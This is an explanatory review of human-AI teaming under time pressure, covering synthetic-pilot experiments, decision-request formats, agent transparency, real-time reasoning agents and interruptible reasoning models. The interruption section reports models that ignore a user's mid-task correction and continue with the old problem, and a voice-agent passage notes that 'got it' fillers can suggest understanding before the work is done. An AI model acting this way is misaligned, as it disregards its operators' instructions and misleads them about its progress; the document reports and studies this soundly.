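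In an early experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the 20 teams that theirs was a program. Those teams liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission, but the two groups' overall scores were about the same. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, add that these teams planned less and handled targets less efficiently. They may not have firmly believed that the pilot was a program, since 90 per cent of their navigators and photographers later answered yes when asked if they had suspected the pilot was human. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

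McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, then tested a real program against human pilots, with ten teams of each type. The synthetic pilot ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thought. In the control teams, the pilot was a volunteer as new to the task as the other two members. In the third group, an experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script for exchanging information at the right moments. Cooke and colleagues give the average results:

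| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human | Experienced human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

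The team score depends most on how quickly the team takes good photographs. The efficiency score loses one point for every second the aircraft spends within range of a target and 200 points for each bad or missed photograph.

Teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as the inexperienced human teams, and the gap between 293 and 249 could easily be due to chance. The synthetic teams were less efficient at individual targets, and both groups were well behind the teams with an experienced pilot. When something unexpected happened, such as a new target appearing, the experienced pilots' teams had odds of dealing with it about four times those of the inexperienced teams and seven times those of the synthetic teams.

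In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the synthetic pilot scored 889, well above the human average. With human partners it scored only 608, so most of its difficulty was probably in working with people rather than flying. In four missions it stopped responding, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates.

The synthetic teams sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. In the inexperienced human teams, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 over the five missions, as people learned what their colleagues needed and when. In the synthetic teams, this number stayed between five and six. These teams asked few questions from the start and also volunteered little, so they exchanged too little information. Demir and colleagues also found that one member's habits gradually change how the others communicate, an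 effect they call entrainment. A machine that only answers questions may therefore lead its human colleagues to volunteer less information to each other.

These results support pushing information but do not isolate its effect, because some of the experienced pilot's advantage came from flying better and pulling information with well-timed questions. The program's limited English is also out of date, since current language models can interpret the misspelt and ambiguous messages that it handled badly. Timing remains a problem, because a program that correctly interprets every message it receives can still fail to send one that somebody needs.

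Equipment failures make this more important. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 30 teams worked with an "AI" pilot that was played by an experimenter and never volunteered information. When screens went blank or the pilot malfunctioned, the two human members volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but trust between them and the pilot fell. The pilot's silence and its malfunctions may each have contributed, and the experiment did not separate their effects. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of work on remotely run ships, also attributes poor coordination in unexpected events to software that does not anticipate people's needs. The review relies partly on the same aircraft research, so its support is not fully independent.

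### Fixed phrases and read-back

The researchers gave the synthetic pilot's colleagues a template for their messages, because an ambiguous message could make the synthetic pilot malfunction. Fixed phrases help people too, because both sides know the meaning in advance. When every message has the same order, a missing item is also easy to spot. In aviation radio, for instance, "roger" means only that the listener has received the message, so it does not answer a question such as "Are you at 2,000 feet?"

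A fixed phrase can still be badly worded, as TCAS's "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" showed, so designers have to test phrases on people under pressure. They also need to allow free text, because a template covers only the situations its designer thought of.

Read-back protects against mishearing. It has three steps:

1. The sender gives an instruction, such as "descend to 2,000 feet".
2. The receiver repeats the part that matters: "descending to 2,000 feet".
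3. The sender compares this with what they meant and corrects any difference.

A spoken read-back takes perhaps 3 s, which is too long for emergency braking. Read-back causes less delay when the machine receives the instruction, because the software can display its interpretation almost at once. It can also start on any part of the instruction that is easy to reverse, such as slowing down, while the operator checks the rest.

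Repeating an order word for word does not reveal that the sender has misjudged its effect. In the second Patriot case, a crew could have perfectly repeated the order to bring the launchers to ready and still fired. Reading back the consequence, such as "launchers ready, automatic mode will now engage this track", would have told the tactical director what he was missing. Software is well suited to this because it can work out what an instruction will do in the current mode. For irreversible actions, this kind of read-back is usually worth the extra seconds if the situation allows them.

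### Intent, deadline and fallback action together

A request for a decision should contain what the operator would otherwise have to ask. Suppose the driverless taxi that has stopped behind a fallen tree sends this message at 14:32:05:

| Field | Content | Question it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Car 12, stopped on Mill Road, empty | Which car is it, and is anyone in danger? |
| Problem | Fallen tree blocks the lane | Why has it stopped? |
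| Intent | Cross the centre line for 30 m at 10 km/h | What will it do if I agree? |
| Evidence | Oncoming lane clear for 100 m, live picture attached | How does it know that this is safe? |
| Decision | Approve or refuse the crossing | What does it need from me? |
| Deadline | 14:32:35 | How long do I have? |
| Fallback action | Turn back and take a detour, 6 minutes longer | What happens if I don't answer? |

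The seven entries come to about 40 words, or 10 seconds of reading at four words a second. If the message left out three of these facts and the assistant needed 5 seconds to find each one, the decision would take 15 seconds longer.

The deadline is a clock time because the message may wait in a queue before the assistant reads it. After a 12 s wait, "30 seconds left" would be wrong, but "14:32:35" would still be correct. Like the expiry time on a command, the deadline also lets the car discard a late answer.

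Giving the deadline and fallback together helps an assistant decide which request to answer first. If the assistant ignores this request, an empty car is delayed by six minutes. If another car's fallback is to stop in a motorway lane, that car's request should come first, even if its deadline is a little later. An assistant who saw only the deadlines would probably answer them in the opposite order.

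The message requires one decision, unlike the Austin prompt, which combined two questions in a single yes or no. Whatever the assistant answers, the car has to check the oncoming lane again before it moves. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 m in about 7 s, so the evidence goes out of date long before the deadline.

Operators can state their intent in the same compact way. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force system in which one person directs several uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays", as a sports coach might. The operator specifies the goal, and software agents propose which vehicles should carry it out and how. The operator can change any part of a play while it is running, and the software reassigns the vehicles accordingly. One short message replaces separate instructions to each vehicle, provided the operator and the software interpret the play the same way.

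### How much explanation helps

Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model to describe what a machine should show its operator. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current actions and plans. The taxi plans to cross the centre line.
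- Level 2 adds its reasoning. The tree blocks the lane, and a detour would take six minutes.
- Level 3 adds its projection of what will happen. The taxi expects to be back in its own lane within 15 s.

Across simulations with IMPACT and with a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, Chen and colleagues found that operators performed better as the agents became more transparent. The effect on speed is less settled. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found that transparency improved performance without increasing workload or response time. They contrast this with earlier research, in which better performance came with more workload and slower responses.

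In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with about 130 people, greater transparency helped people make correct decisions somewhat faster and lowered their workload. Showing how confident the automation was had no effect on decision speed or workload. But *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, finds that results for situation awareness were mixed and varied with how designers presented the information and how researchers measured its effect.

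*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* offers a plausible reason for the disagreement. A car that gives the cause of a hold-up reduces its passenger's mental work by saving them from guessing, but a long description or a busy animation adds work. An explanation therefore saves time if it replaces reasoning the operator would otherwise do, and adds time if the operator must still do that reasoning. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 s to read, half the time available in the taxi example.

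More recent work on AI advice gives another reason to keep explanations short. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that written explanations often raised people's trust and sense of understanding without reliably improving their judgement. In one study of group decisions, explanations helped people reject wrong advice, but the groups took longer to decide. Most of these studies involved tasks such as assessing loans or planning meals, where a slower answer does little harm.

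For urgent work, a reasonable design shows the plan and its expected result at once and keeps the full reasoning one click away. Because the operator sees the reasoning only after clicking, the first view should also include anything that would change most people's decision, such as a blocked camera.

### When to interrupt and when to hold a message

A message that arrives while the operator is busy delays two tasks, because the operator has to pick up the first one again afterwards. Software can often avoid this by holding the message until a natural break, such as the moment the operator submits an answer to another machine. It can safely hold a question until

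latest sending time = deadline for action − (message out + noticing, understanding and choosing + message back)

where the deadline for action is the last moment at which the machine can start to carry out the decision. Suppose a car will reach roadworks in 60 s and needs 10 s to slow down and change course. Messages take 0.3 s in total, and a slow operator may need 15 s to answer. The car can then hold its question for almost 35 s. If the operator becomes free after 12 s, the software sends it then. If no break comes, it interrupts at 35 s regardless. The calculation should use a slow response time, not an average one.

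If the machine holds every message, an operator who has heard nothing for ten minutes starts each decision without context. TCAS deals with this by sounding a traffic alert some seconds before it gives an instruction. A car could likewise silently mark the roadworks on the operator's map as soon as it detects them, and send its question later.

Operators also need to see when information has stopped arriving. When Cooke and colleagues cut communication links in one of the text-chat experiments, the teams largely failed to notice, because slow replies were normal. Showing how long ago each machine last sent an update would make such a break visible.

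### Replacing chat with a shared workspace

People and machines can all read and update a single record of the situation instead of sending each other messages. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, October 2025) tested such a workspace, the HMS-HI framework, in a simulated response to chemical spills in a city.

The researchers recruited only six people, with expertise in fields such as emergency response, chemical engineering and logistics. They worked in teams of three, as an incident commander, a chemical specialist and a logistics officer. The spills, the city, the residents, the emergency calls and the response crews were all simulated. The five AI agents were real software, built on the Qwen-VL model, which can process text and images. Each run lasted 60 simulated minutes.

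In the workspace, an agent that detects a fire in a building updates the building's status in a shared database and attaches the evidence, and the other agents read it there. People see the change on a map, and only high-priority events trigger an alert. Software assigns each task according to skills and current workload, though any person can override the assignment. When an agent completes a task, it must supply its answer, its confidence, its reasons and links to the evidence. A person who rejects the answer picks a reason, such as "outdated data", and can enter a correction. The format does not include a deadline or a fallback action.

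Melih and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements and report averages over 20 runs of each:

| Arrangement | Time to containment | Casualties | Resources sent wrongly | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55.2 min | 185.4 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| AI plans, one person approves | 41.8 min | 112.9 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| Shared workspace | 29.5 min | 31.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |
| AI alone | 24.1 min | 240.1 | 42.5% | not applicable |

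The AI agents working alone contained spills fastest, but their runs had the most casualties, so containment time by itself is a poor measure of success. With the workspace, containment took 5.4 minutes longer and there were about an eighth as many casualties.

In another comparison, the researchers replaced the workspace with a chat log. Casualties rose from 31.5 to 142.8, more than in the arrangement where one person approved plans, and workload rose from 24.7 to 75.1. The researchers did not report a containment time for the chat version, so the results do not show how much time the workspace itself saved.

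The approval arrangement was also unusually rigid. The agents wrote one complete plan, the commander could only accept or reject it, and a rejection sent them back to the start. After a surprise explosion 28 minutes into the simulation, the agents spent four minutes writing a new 25-step plan. The confused commander rejected it, and the response stalled for eight minutes. With the workspace, the team had an approved plan two minutes after the explosion. But the workspace also allowed three people to contribute instead of one, and let them correct part of a plan without discarding the rest. Either change could explain much of the gain.

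There are more basic reasons for caution. If the six participants shared the work equally, each took part in ten runs of every arrangement that involved people, or 30 hours of simulation. They would have learned a lot along the way, and the paper does not give the order of the runs. It also reports no significance tests, describes no ethical approval, and labels its timeline of the explosion a placeholder.

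The 55.2-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with a 60-minute run. A spill that begins at minute 28 can take at most 32 minutes to contain before the run ends. The average could reach 55.2 only if nearly every spill began at the start and lasted almost to the end. The study is interesting as a description of a design, but its numbers are too uncertain to use for planning. One study in the review by Samu and colleagues offers some independent support. It found that an AI tool with structured visual overviews was less mentally demanding than a chat interface, but the task was finding themes in text, with no emergency or time limit.

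### Seeing the same data and understanding it the same way

Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that people can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they have different assumptions, authority and incentives. This objection would apply even to a well-tested workspace. Farnell calls knowing what is happening "situational awareness", and agreeing on what it means and how to respond "shared understanding". Dashboards can provide situational awareness without shared understanding, and faster analysis may then only help people act sooner on conflicting plans.

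In one example of a naval crisis, an adversary closes off the waters around a chain of islands for three days. If staff ask an AI system for the best course of action before they agree on the political aims and the acceptable risk of escalation, its answer may be technically sound but still reflect the assumptions of a single branch of the armed forces. The other branches will interpret the same plan differently.

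Farnell argues from military experience and offers no measurements, but a case in the HMS-HI study fits the argument. After the explosion, the logistics officer saw the new incident on the map and moved two hazardous-materials crews to it from a task marked low priority. Everyone could see the move immediately. If the chemical specialist had thought the original task more dangerous, the map would have shown them both the same facts, and they would still have had to settle the disagreement by talking during the emergency.

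Teams can have much of that conversation beforehand. A commander can decide in advance whether protecting residents comes before containing a spill, who may move crews without asking, and which assumptions would have to fail before the plan changes. The workspace can then display those decisions next to the live data. Deciding early saves time during the emergency and lets the software check whether a proposed action conflicts with what the team agreed.

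## How AI agents act on time while still reasoning

In the simulated chemical spill, the AI agents spent four minutes writing a new plan after the surprise explosion. Language models are prone to delays like this because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them more accurate on hard problems but slower. If the situation changes while a model is still writing, its answer can be right for the earlier situation but out of date.

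Most tests of AI agents don't reveal this weakness, because the test environment stays the same until the agent acts, so the agent can reason for as long as it needs. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built games that advance at fixed intervals. If the agent has no action ready when the next step comes, the software applies a default one, such as standing still or carrying on in the same direction.

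The default action serves as a fallback while an agent is still reasoning, and it is often a poor one. In Snake, where the player steers a growing snake around obstacles, the snake moved forward by default while one agent was still planning. The agent then followed a plan made for the snake's earlier position and hit a wall.

### Tokens as a measure of time

Researchers often express time pressure as the number of tokens a model can generate before the environment moves on. This makes a test repeatable on any hardware, but a designer needs seconds:

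time = tokens × seconds per token

At 100 tokens a second, a model takes 40 seconds to generate 4,000 tokens and half a second to generate 50. Real speeds vary widely. Wen and colleagues measured 0.047 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second, on the commercial service that ran their DeepSeek models. At that speed, 4,000 tokens would take more than three minutes.

The same formula can be used to calculate how much reasoning fits into a shared decision. If the time budget is 10 s, and messages, the operator and the machinery take 5.3 s, the model has 4.7 s left. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, but 4.7 s is enough for only 470 at 100 tokens a second, or about 100 at the speed that Wen and colleagues measured.

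Token counts are a good way to estimate response time for long answers, where generating text takes up nearly all the time, but they are less reliable for very short ones. For example, if the model runs in a distant data centre and messages take 0.15 s each way, a half-second limit leaves only 0.2 s for generating text. At 100 tokens per second, that is enough for 20 tokens instead of 50.

Cutting the model off at the time limit doesn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it scored about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 0.39. R1 produced useful actions mainly when its reasoning finished in time. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways for an agent to keep acting while the reasoning continues.

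### DPT-Agent: a fast controller that a slower model rewrites

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPT-Agent, a system named after dual process theory, the idea in psychology that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must serve burgers before the orders expire. A burger earns 15 to 25 points, a missed order loses 10, and a player can act every quarter of a second.

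When a language model chose every action itself, there was a trade-off between speed and ability. The reasoning model o3-mini took 5.1 s per action and finished with −20.5 points, while GPT-4o took 0.9 s and scored 46. Many small models answered quickly but chose actions that earned nothing. A simple set of fixed rules scored 65, more than any of the models.

DPT-Agent keeps those rules and lets a language model change them during the game:

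1. Control: a rule-based controller picks the next task, normally for the order closest to expiring, and a path-finding program turns it into moves. This part never waits for the language model.
2. Partner: the language model periodically reads the record of the game and writes a short description of the other cook's habits.
3. Review: it also works out why the team lost points or time, and writes guidelines for the rest of the game.
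4. Rewriting: it turns the description and guidelines into short pieces of code, each with a condition and a task, such as "if fewer than three pieces of beef are ready, cook beef". The controller carries out these urgent tasks first and then returns to its normal rules.

In one game, the model recognised within 20 s that its partner specialised in beef, and it recommended that the agent handle lettuce and bread instead.

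Zhang and colleagues first paired the agent with scripted partners that could do only one job. Across 17 models and settings, DPT-Agent averaged 46.6 points, compared with 11.8 for ReAct and 15.5 for Reflexion, two common ways of organising a language-model agent. The slowest setting of o3-mini took about 36 s per response. It scored −43 points in ReAct but 55 in DPT-Agent, because DPT-Agent's controller kept cooking while the model generated each response.

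The researchers then recruited 71 university students and kept the results of 68. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, in random order, on one of two maps. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, quick model.

| Agent | Average score, map 1 | Average score, map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with a controller | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion with a controller | 97.8 | 119.7 |
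| DPT-Agent without the partner description | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

DPT-Agent's lead on the second map is large compared with the statistical uncertainty, but its lead on the first could be due to chance. The gain from describing the partner, eight or nine points on each map, could also be due to chance. On the second map, the students preferred the version without the partner description, which also did slightly more of the work.

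With GPT-4o-mini on the first map, DPT-Agent beat ReAct by about 60 points when the partner followed a script but by only 12.5 when the partner was a person. People can make up for a weak teammate in ways that a script can't. ReAct also had a rule-based controller added for the human trials, which probably accounts for part of the change.

The trials with students didn't include the controller on its own, so they show that DPT-Agent is better than other ways of adding a language model, but not that adding one improves on fixed rules. When the agents played alone, the unmodified controller scored 65 points, more than every version that used a language model, including the best DPT-Agent, which scored 60.

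A related system, *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), uses a small language model in place of the rules. The small model chooses among 21 possible tasks by calculating the probability of each. Meanwhile, a larger model infers what the partner knows, how they like to work and what they will do next. With people who followed a fixed strategy, DPMT averaged 121, 101 and 104 points on three kitchen maps, compared with 44, 23 and 9 without the larger model's inferences. In a second experiment, 30 people played in their own way and rated DPMT about 4 out of 5 on each map, compared with about 3 for an earlier agent.

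Inferring the partner's intentions was vital in DPMT but made little difference in DPT-Agent. A likely reason is that DPT-Agent's rules can run a kitchen unaided and DPMT's small model can't. A system for urgent work is more dependable if its fast component performs acceptably when the slow one is late or wrong.

### AgileThinker: acting on an unfinished plan

DPT-Agent's controller benefits from the slow model only after the model has finished a piece of code. Wen and colleagues designed AgileThinker to use the reasoning sooner. It runs two language models in parallel, called the planning thread and the reactive thread:

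1. The planning thread receives the current state of the game and starts to reason about a plan for several steps ahead.
2. The game moves on. The planning thread continues to reason about the old state.
3. Towards the end of each interval, the reactive thread receives the newest state and everything the planning thread has written so far.
4. The reactive thread chooses one action before the interval ends.

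In a game of Snake, the nearest apple was in a spot the snake could not escape from. An agent with only a reactive model took the apple and crashed three steps later. In AgileThinker, the planning thread had identified the trap but hadn't finished its plan. The reactive thread read its partial reasoning and headed for a safer apple.

The researchers compared AgileThinker with each kind of model alone in three games: Snake, a road-crossing game called Freeway and a simpler version of Overcooked. The table gives average scores at medium difficulty, with the intervals converted to time.

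| Tokens per step | At 100 tokens a second | At the measured speed | Planning only | Reactive only | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 5.3 min | 25 min | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 2.7 min | 13 min | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 80 s | 6.3 min | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 40 s | 3.2 min | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, planning alone scored slightly higher than AgileThinker. Its score collapsed when the time between steps became too short for it to finish reasoning, while AgileThinker's fell gradually. The reactive agent always answered in time, so shorter steps didn't affect its score, but it did badly on harder games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as difficulty rose, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

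Despite these averages, the reactive agent sometimes scored higher than AgileThinker. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.48 and AgileThinker scored 0.42. When the researchers repeated the tests at high difficulty with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent was ahead in two of the three games at 4,000 tokens. In these cases, a partly finished, outdated plan may distract the reactive thread more than it helps.

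AgileThinker's performance also depends on when the reactive thread starts within each interval. If it starts too late, it has too little time to use the plan well, and if it starts too early, it misses the planning thread's latest reasoning. The best allowance for the reactive thread was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, though a rough setting still beat either model alone. Running two models at once takes more computing power, but this explains little of the gain. When the threads took turns on the same capacity, the scores were 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 in parallel.

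Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program to choose the actions, which does the slow work in advance, as ACAS X does for aircraft. In Freeway, where a program can search all the possible moves, this approach scored 0.70 at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.23 for planning directly. It did worse in Overcooked, where the right move depends on what the other cook is trying to do.

The other cook in Overcooked was a script that picked its task at random, and the other two games had no partner. The researchers also ran the games by the clock, with six minutes between steps, which is closer to the pace of managing a slow-moving flood than to that of driving. AgileThinker again did best, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planning agent.

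### Training a model under time pressure

Both AgileThinker and DPT-Agent rely on their designers to divide the work between a fast part and a slow one. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, a preprint dated 26 November, instead trained a single model to decide for itself when to stop reasoning and act. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and adjusts towards whatever earned the most reward. The training combined three techniques:

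1. Real-time practice: the model trains in games that move on while it reasons. If it deliberates in front of an oncoming car, it loses, so it can learn when a long chain of reasoning isn't worth the time.
2. New observations: the software inserts each new state of the game into the model's text while it is still reasoning. In ordinary training, the model receives nothing new until it has acted.
3. Gradually rising pressure: training starts with 1,600 tokens per step. To reach a target of 50, the software shortens the interval by about a fifth after every 40 rounds of training, for 640 rounds.

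Schneider and colleagues tested the result in Snake and in Frogger, where a frog must cross several lanes of traffic. The agents had trained on some of the tasks, though with different layouts, and one task in each game was unfamiliar. The table shows how much of its reward each agent lost when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50.

| Agent | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
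| Trained with all three techniques | 18% | 31% |
| S1, trained with a fixed limit on reasoning | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in games that wait | at least 97% | at least 97% |

AgileThinker's results in the two studies are compatible because the conditions differed. At 100 tokens a second, intervals lasted from half a second to 4 s in Schneider and colleagues' later study, but at least 40 s in Wen and colleagues' earlier one. The easiest setting in the later study was therefore ten times as fast as the hardest in the earlier one. The shorter intervals resemble those in traffic, and the longer ones resemble those in planning a rescue. The later study also ran AgileThinker on a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had trained only in games that wait for each move. The much larger DeepSeek models might plan better, but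 they would probably also take longer to generate each token.

The researchers added the techniques one at a time in Snake to measure what each contributed. A score of 1 means the agent earned all the available reward.

| Training | Familiar, 200 tokens | Familiar, 100 tokens | Familiar, 50 tokens | Unfamiliar, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
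| + new observations while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice made the largest difference at every speed, although new observations added almost as much on familiar tasks at 200 tokens. New observations added little at 50 tokens, perhaps because the model has to act before it can make much use of them. Raising the pressure gradually helped most on familiar tasks at high speed. It helped far less on the unfamiliar task at 50 tokens, so some of what the model learned may be specific to the games it practised.

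Lost games in Frogger help to explain these results. The researchers divided these losses into those where a car hit the agent while it was still thinking and those where it made a bad move. On the unfamiliar task at 50 tokens, the model trained in games that wait for each move lost every game by acting too late. S1, which always had to act within its limit, was never late but made a fatal mistake in 76 per cent of games. The model trained with all three techniques won 69 per cent of games, lost 19 per cent by acting too late and lost 12 per cent through bad moves. The fixed limit on reasoning therefore prevented late moves but led to hasty ones, whereas the full training reduced both kinds of loss.

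This kind of training requires control over the speed of the environment. Trainers can slow down a simulator for a beginner, but they can't slow down real traffic. The experiment also used one small model and two simple games, measured time only in tokens, and included no partners, human or scripted.

### What games can show about high-risk work

Researchers can compare designs fairly in games, because they can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change only one thing. They can also learn why a design fails, as in the Frogger analysis. Both kinds of finding could plausibly apply in other settings, since any model that reasons too long will miss deadlines.

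The scores are weak evidence of safety. In Freeway, a player hit by a car goes back to the start, so a collision only delays the agent. An average score can therefore hide the errors that matter most in a vehicle or a hospital. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Schneider and colleagues played 2,048 games for each task and speed. Even if an agent had won them all, its true failure rate could still be about one game in 700, which might be far too high for a decision that a fleet of vehicles makes thousands of times a day.

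The games also leave out much of what makes a real emergency difficult. The agents receive the complete, correct state of the kitchen or the road, whereas Uber's software in Tempe spent four of the last six seconds before the crash classifying what it had detected. Nobody in these games has authority over the agent, either. The students in the DPT-Agent trials were fellow cooks who could not approve or veto its actions. A test closer to shared decisions would give a person control over some of the actions and measure what the agent does while it waits for an answer.

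### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An operator may want to stop a model early, hurry it up or correct it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using mathematics and programming problems, some of which took a model more than six minutes. They recorded each model's full reasoning, cut it off at a chosen point between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue.

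When a message told models to stop and answer, they were generally more accurate the longer they had already reasoned, so unfinished reasoning has some value. But on hard problems, models that had to stop early often kept reasoning inside the answer, for instance in code comments, which made some answers up to ten times as long as usual. An operator who presses "answer now" could therefore still wait a long time.

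Asking models to hurry worked well on easy problems. On harder ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. Training or prompting a model to reason briefly may not prevent this. One model panicked in 13 per cent of cases on competition mathematics when it wrote only short drafts of its reasoning, compared with 4 per cent when it reasoned normally.

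Corrections reduced accuracy the most. The researchers changed a detail of the problem, then supplied the correct one partway through, for example that a jury awards scores from 1 upwards, not from 0. Accuracy dropped by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. The model often wrote that the correction conflicted with the original problem and then continued with the old version, even though it had been instructed to expect updates.

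The researchers added a sentence after the correction, worded as if the model had written it, saying that the update came from the user and that the model had verified it. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. Continuing after a correction was also usually quicker than starting again. On programming problems, one model used at most 110 per cent of its original amount of reasoning even after a late correction, whereas restarting at the 90 per cent point would bring the total to about 190 per cent.

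In urgent work, however, that sentence would also remove a useful check. A model that accepts every update as verified will accept a false sensor reading or an order meant for another vehicle. The software should add the sentence only after checking the update's source and age, just as a remotely driven car checks steering commands.

Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, and Schneider and colleagues' results with new observations are early evidence that this can work. The tests mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developers of the strongest commercial models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. It isn't yet clear how well the findings apply to those commercial models. Each test also had only one planned interruption and no live users.

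### Models that listen and speak at once

Voice systems released in 2026 combine fast and slow components in products for ordinary users. Older voice assistants waited for the user to stop speaking, so they could mistake a pause for the end of a sentence and couldn't take in a correction while they talked. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that the company released in ChatGPT on 8 July. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a stronger model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and can keep talking until the result comes back. This division of labour resembles AgileThinker's, except that the fast part holds a conversation. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, the AI company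 Thinking Machines Lab has built a model that alternates between processing 200 ms of input and generating 200 ms of output. That model also takes in video, as *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* reports, so it could in principle respond to something it detects while the user is talking.

A full-duplex speech model, which can listen and speak at once, can't necessarily reason at the same time. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) lists several such models that do no separate reasoning while they listen or speak, and proposes a third channel in which the model writes. *DuplexOmni* (2026) uses one layer for the conversation and another for reasoning in the background. The method in *The Silent Thought* (2026) has the model reason internally while the user is still talking. If an operator takes 5 s to describe a problem, a model that starts reasoning at the first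 word could save up to 5 s.

Fluent conversation can also hide a slow or failed task. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) cites a test with 100 recorded spoken requests that required software tools. One real-time model responded at the right moment in 96 per cent of cases but completed only 60 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. It took an average of 6.89 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 96 m.

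OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-Live with its predecessor on conversation, science questions, web search and telephone support, but reports no tests in high-risk work. GPT-Live says "mhmm" or "got it" to show that it is following, which makes it pleasant to talk to. In high-risk work, however, an operator could take this as confirmation that it has understood an instruction while the background model is still working on it. A system for urgent work would have to give a different signal for each stage of handling an instruction, and read the instruction back before acting.

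## How well people check AI advice under time pressure

An approval rule protects people from a machine's mistakes only if the operator weighs each proposal before answering. An operator who approves whatever the machine recommends delays the decision without improving it. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person follows wrong advice that they could have recognized as wrong.

Rejecting good advice does harm too, so a human check doesn't always help. Write a for the share of cases in which the machine is right, c for the chance that the operator corrects wrong advice, and r for the chance that the operator rejects right advice. The share of decisions that the two get right together is

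a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator corrects half of its mistakes. Together they are right 95 per cent of the time if the operator never rejects good advice, but only 86 per cent if the operator rejects one good recommendation in ten, which is worse than the machine alone. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the same operator can reject only about one good recommendation in 200 before the check lowers accuracy. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and an operator who prevents a rare disaster may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

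### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing a medicine, so participants had everything they needed to find the answer. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

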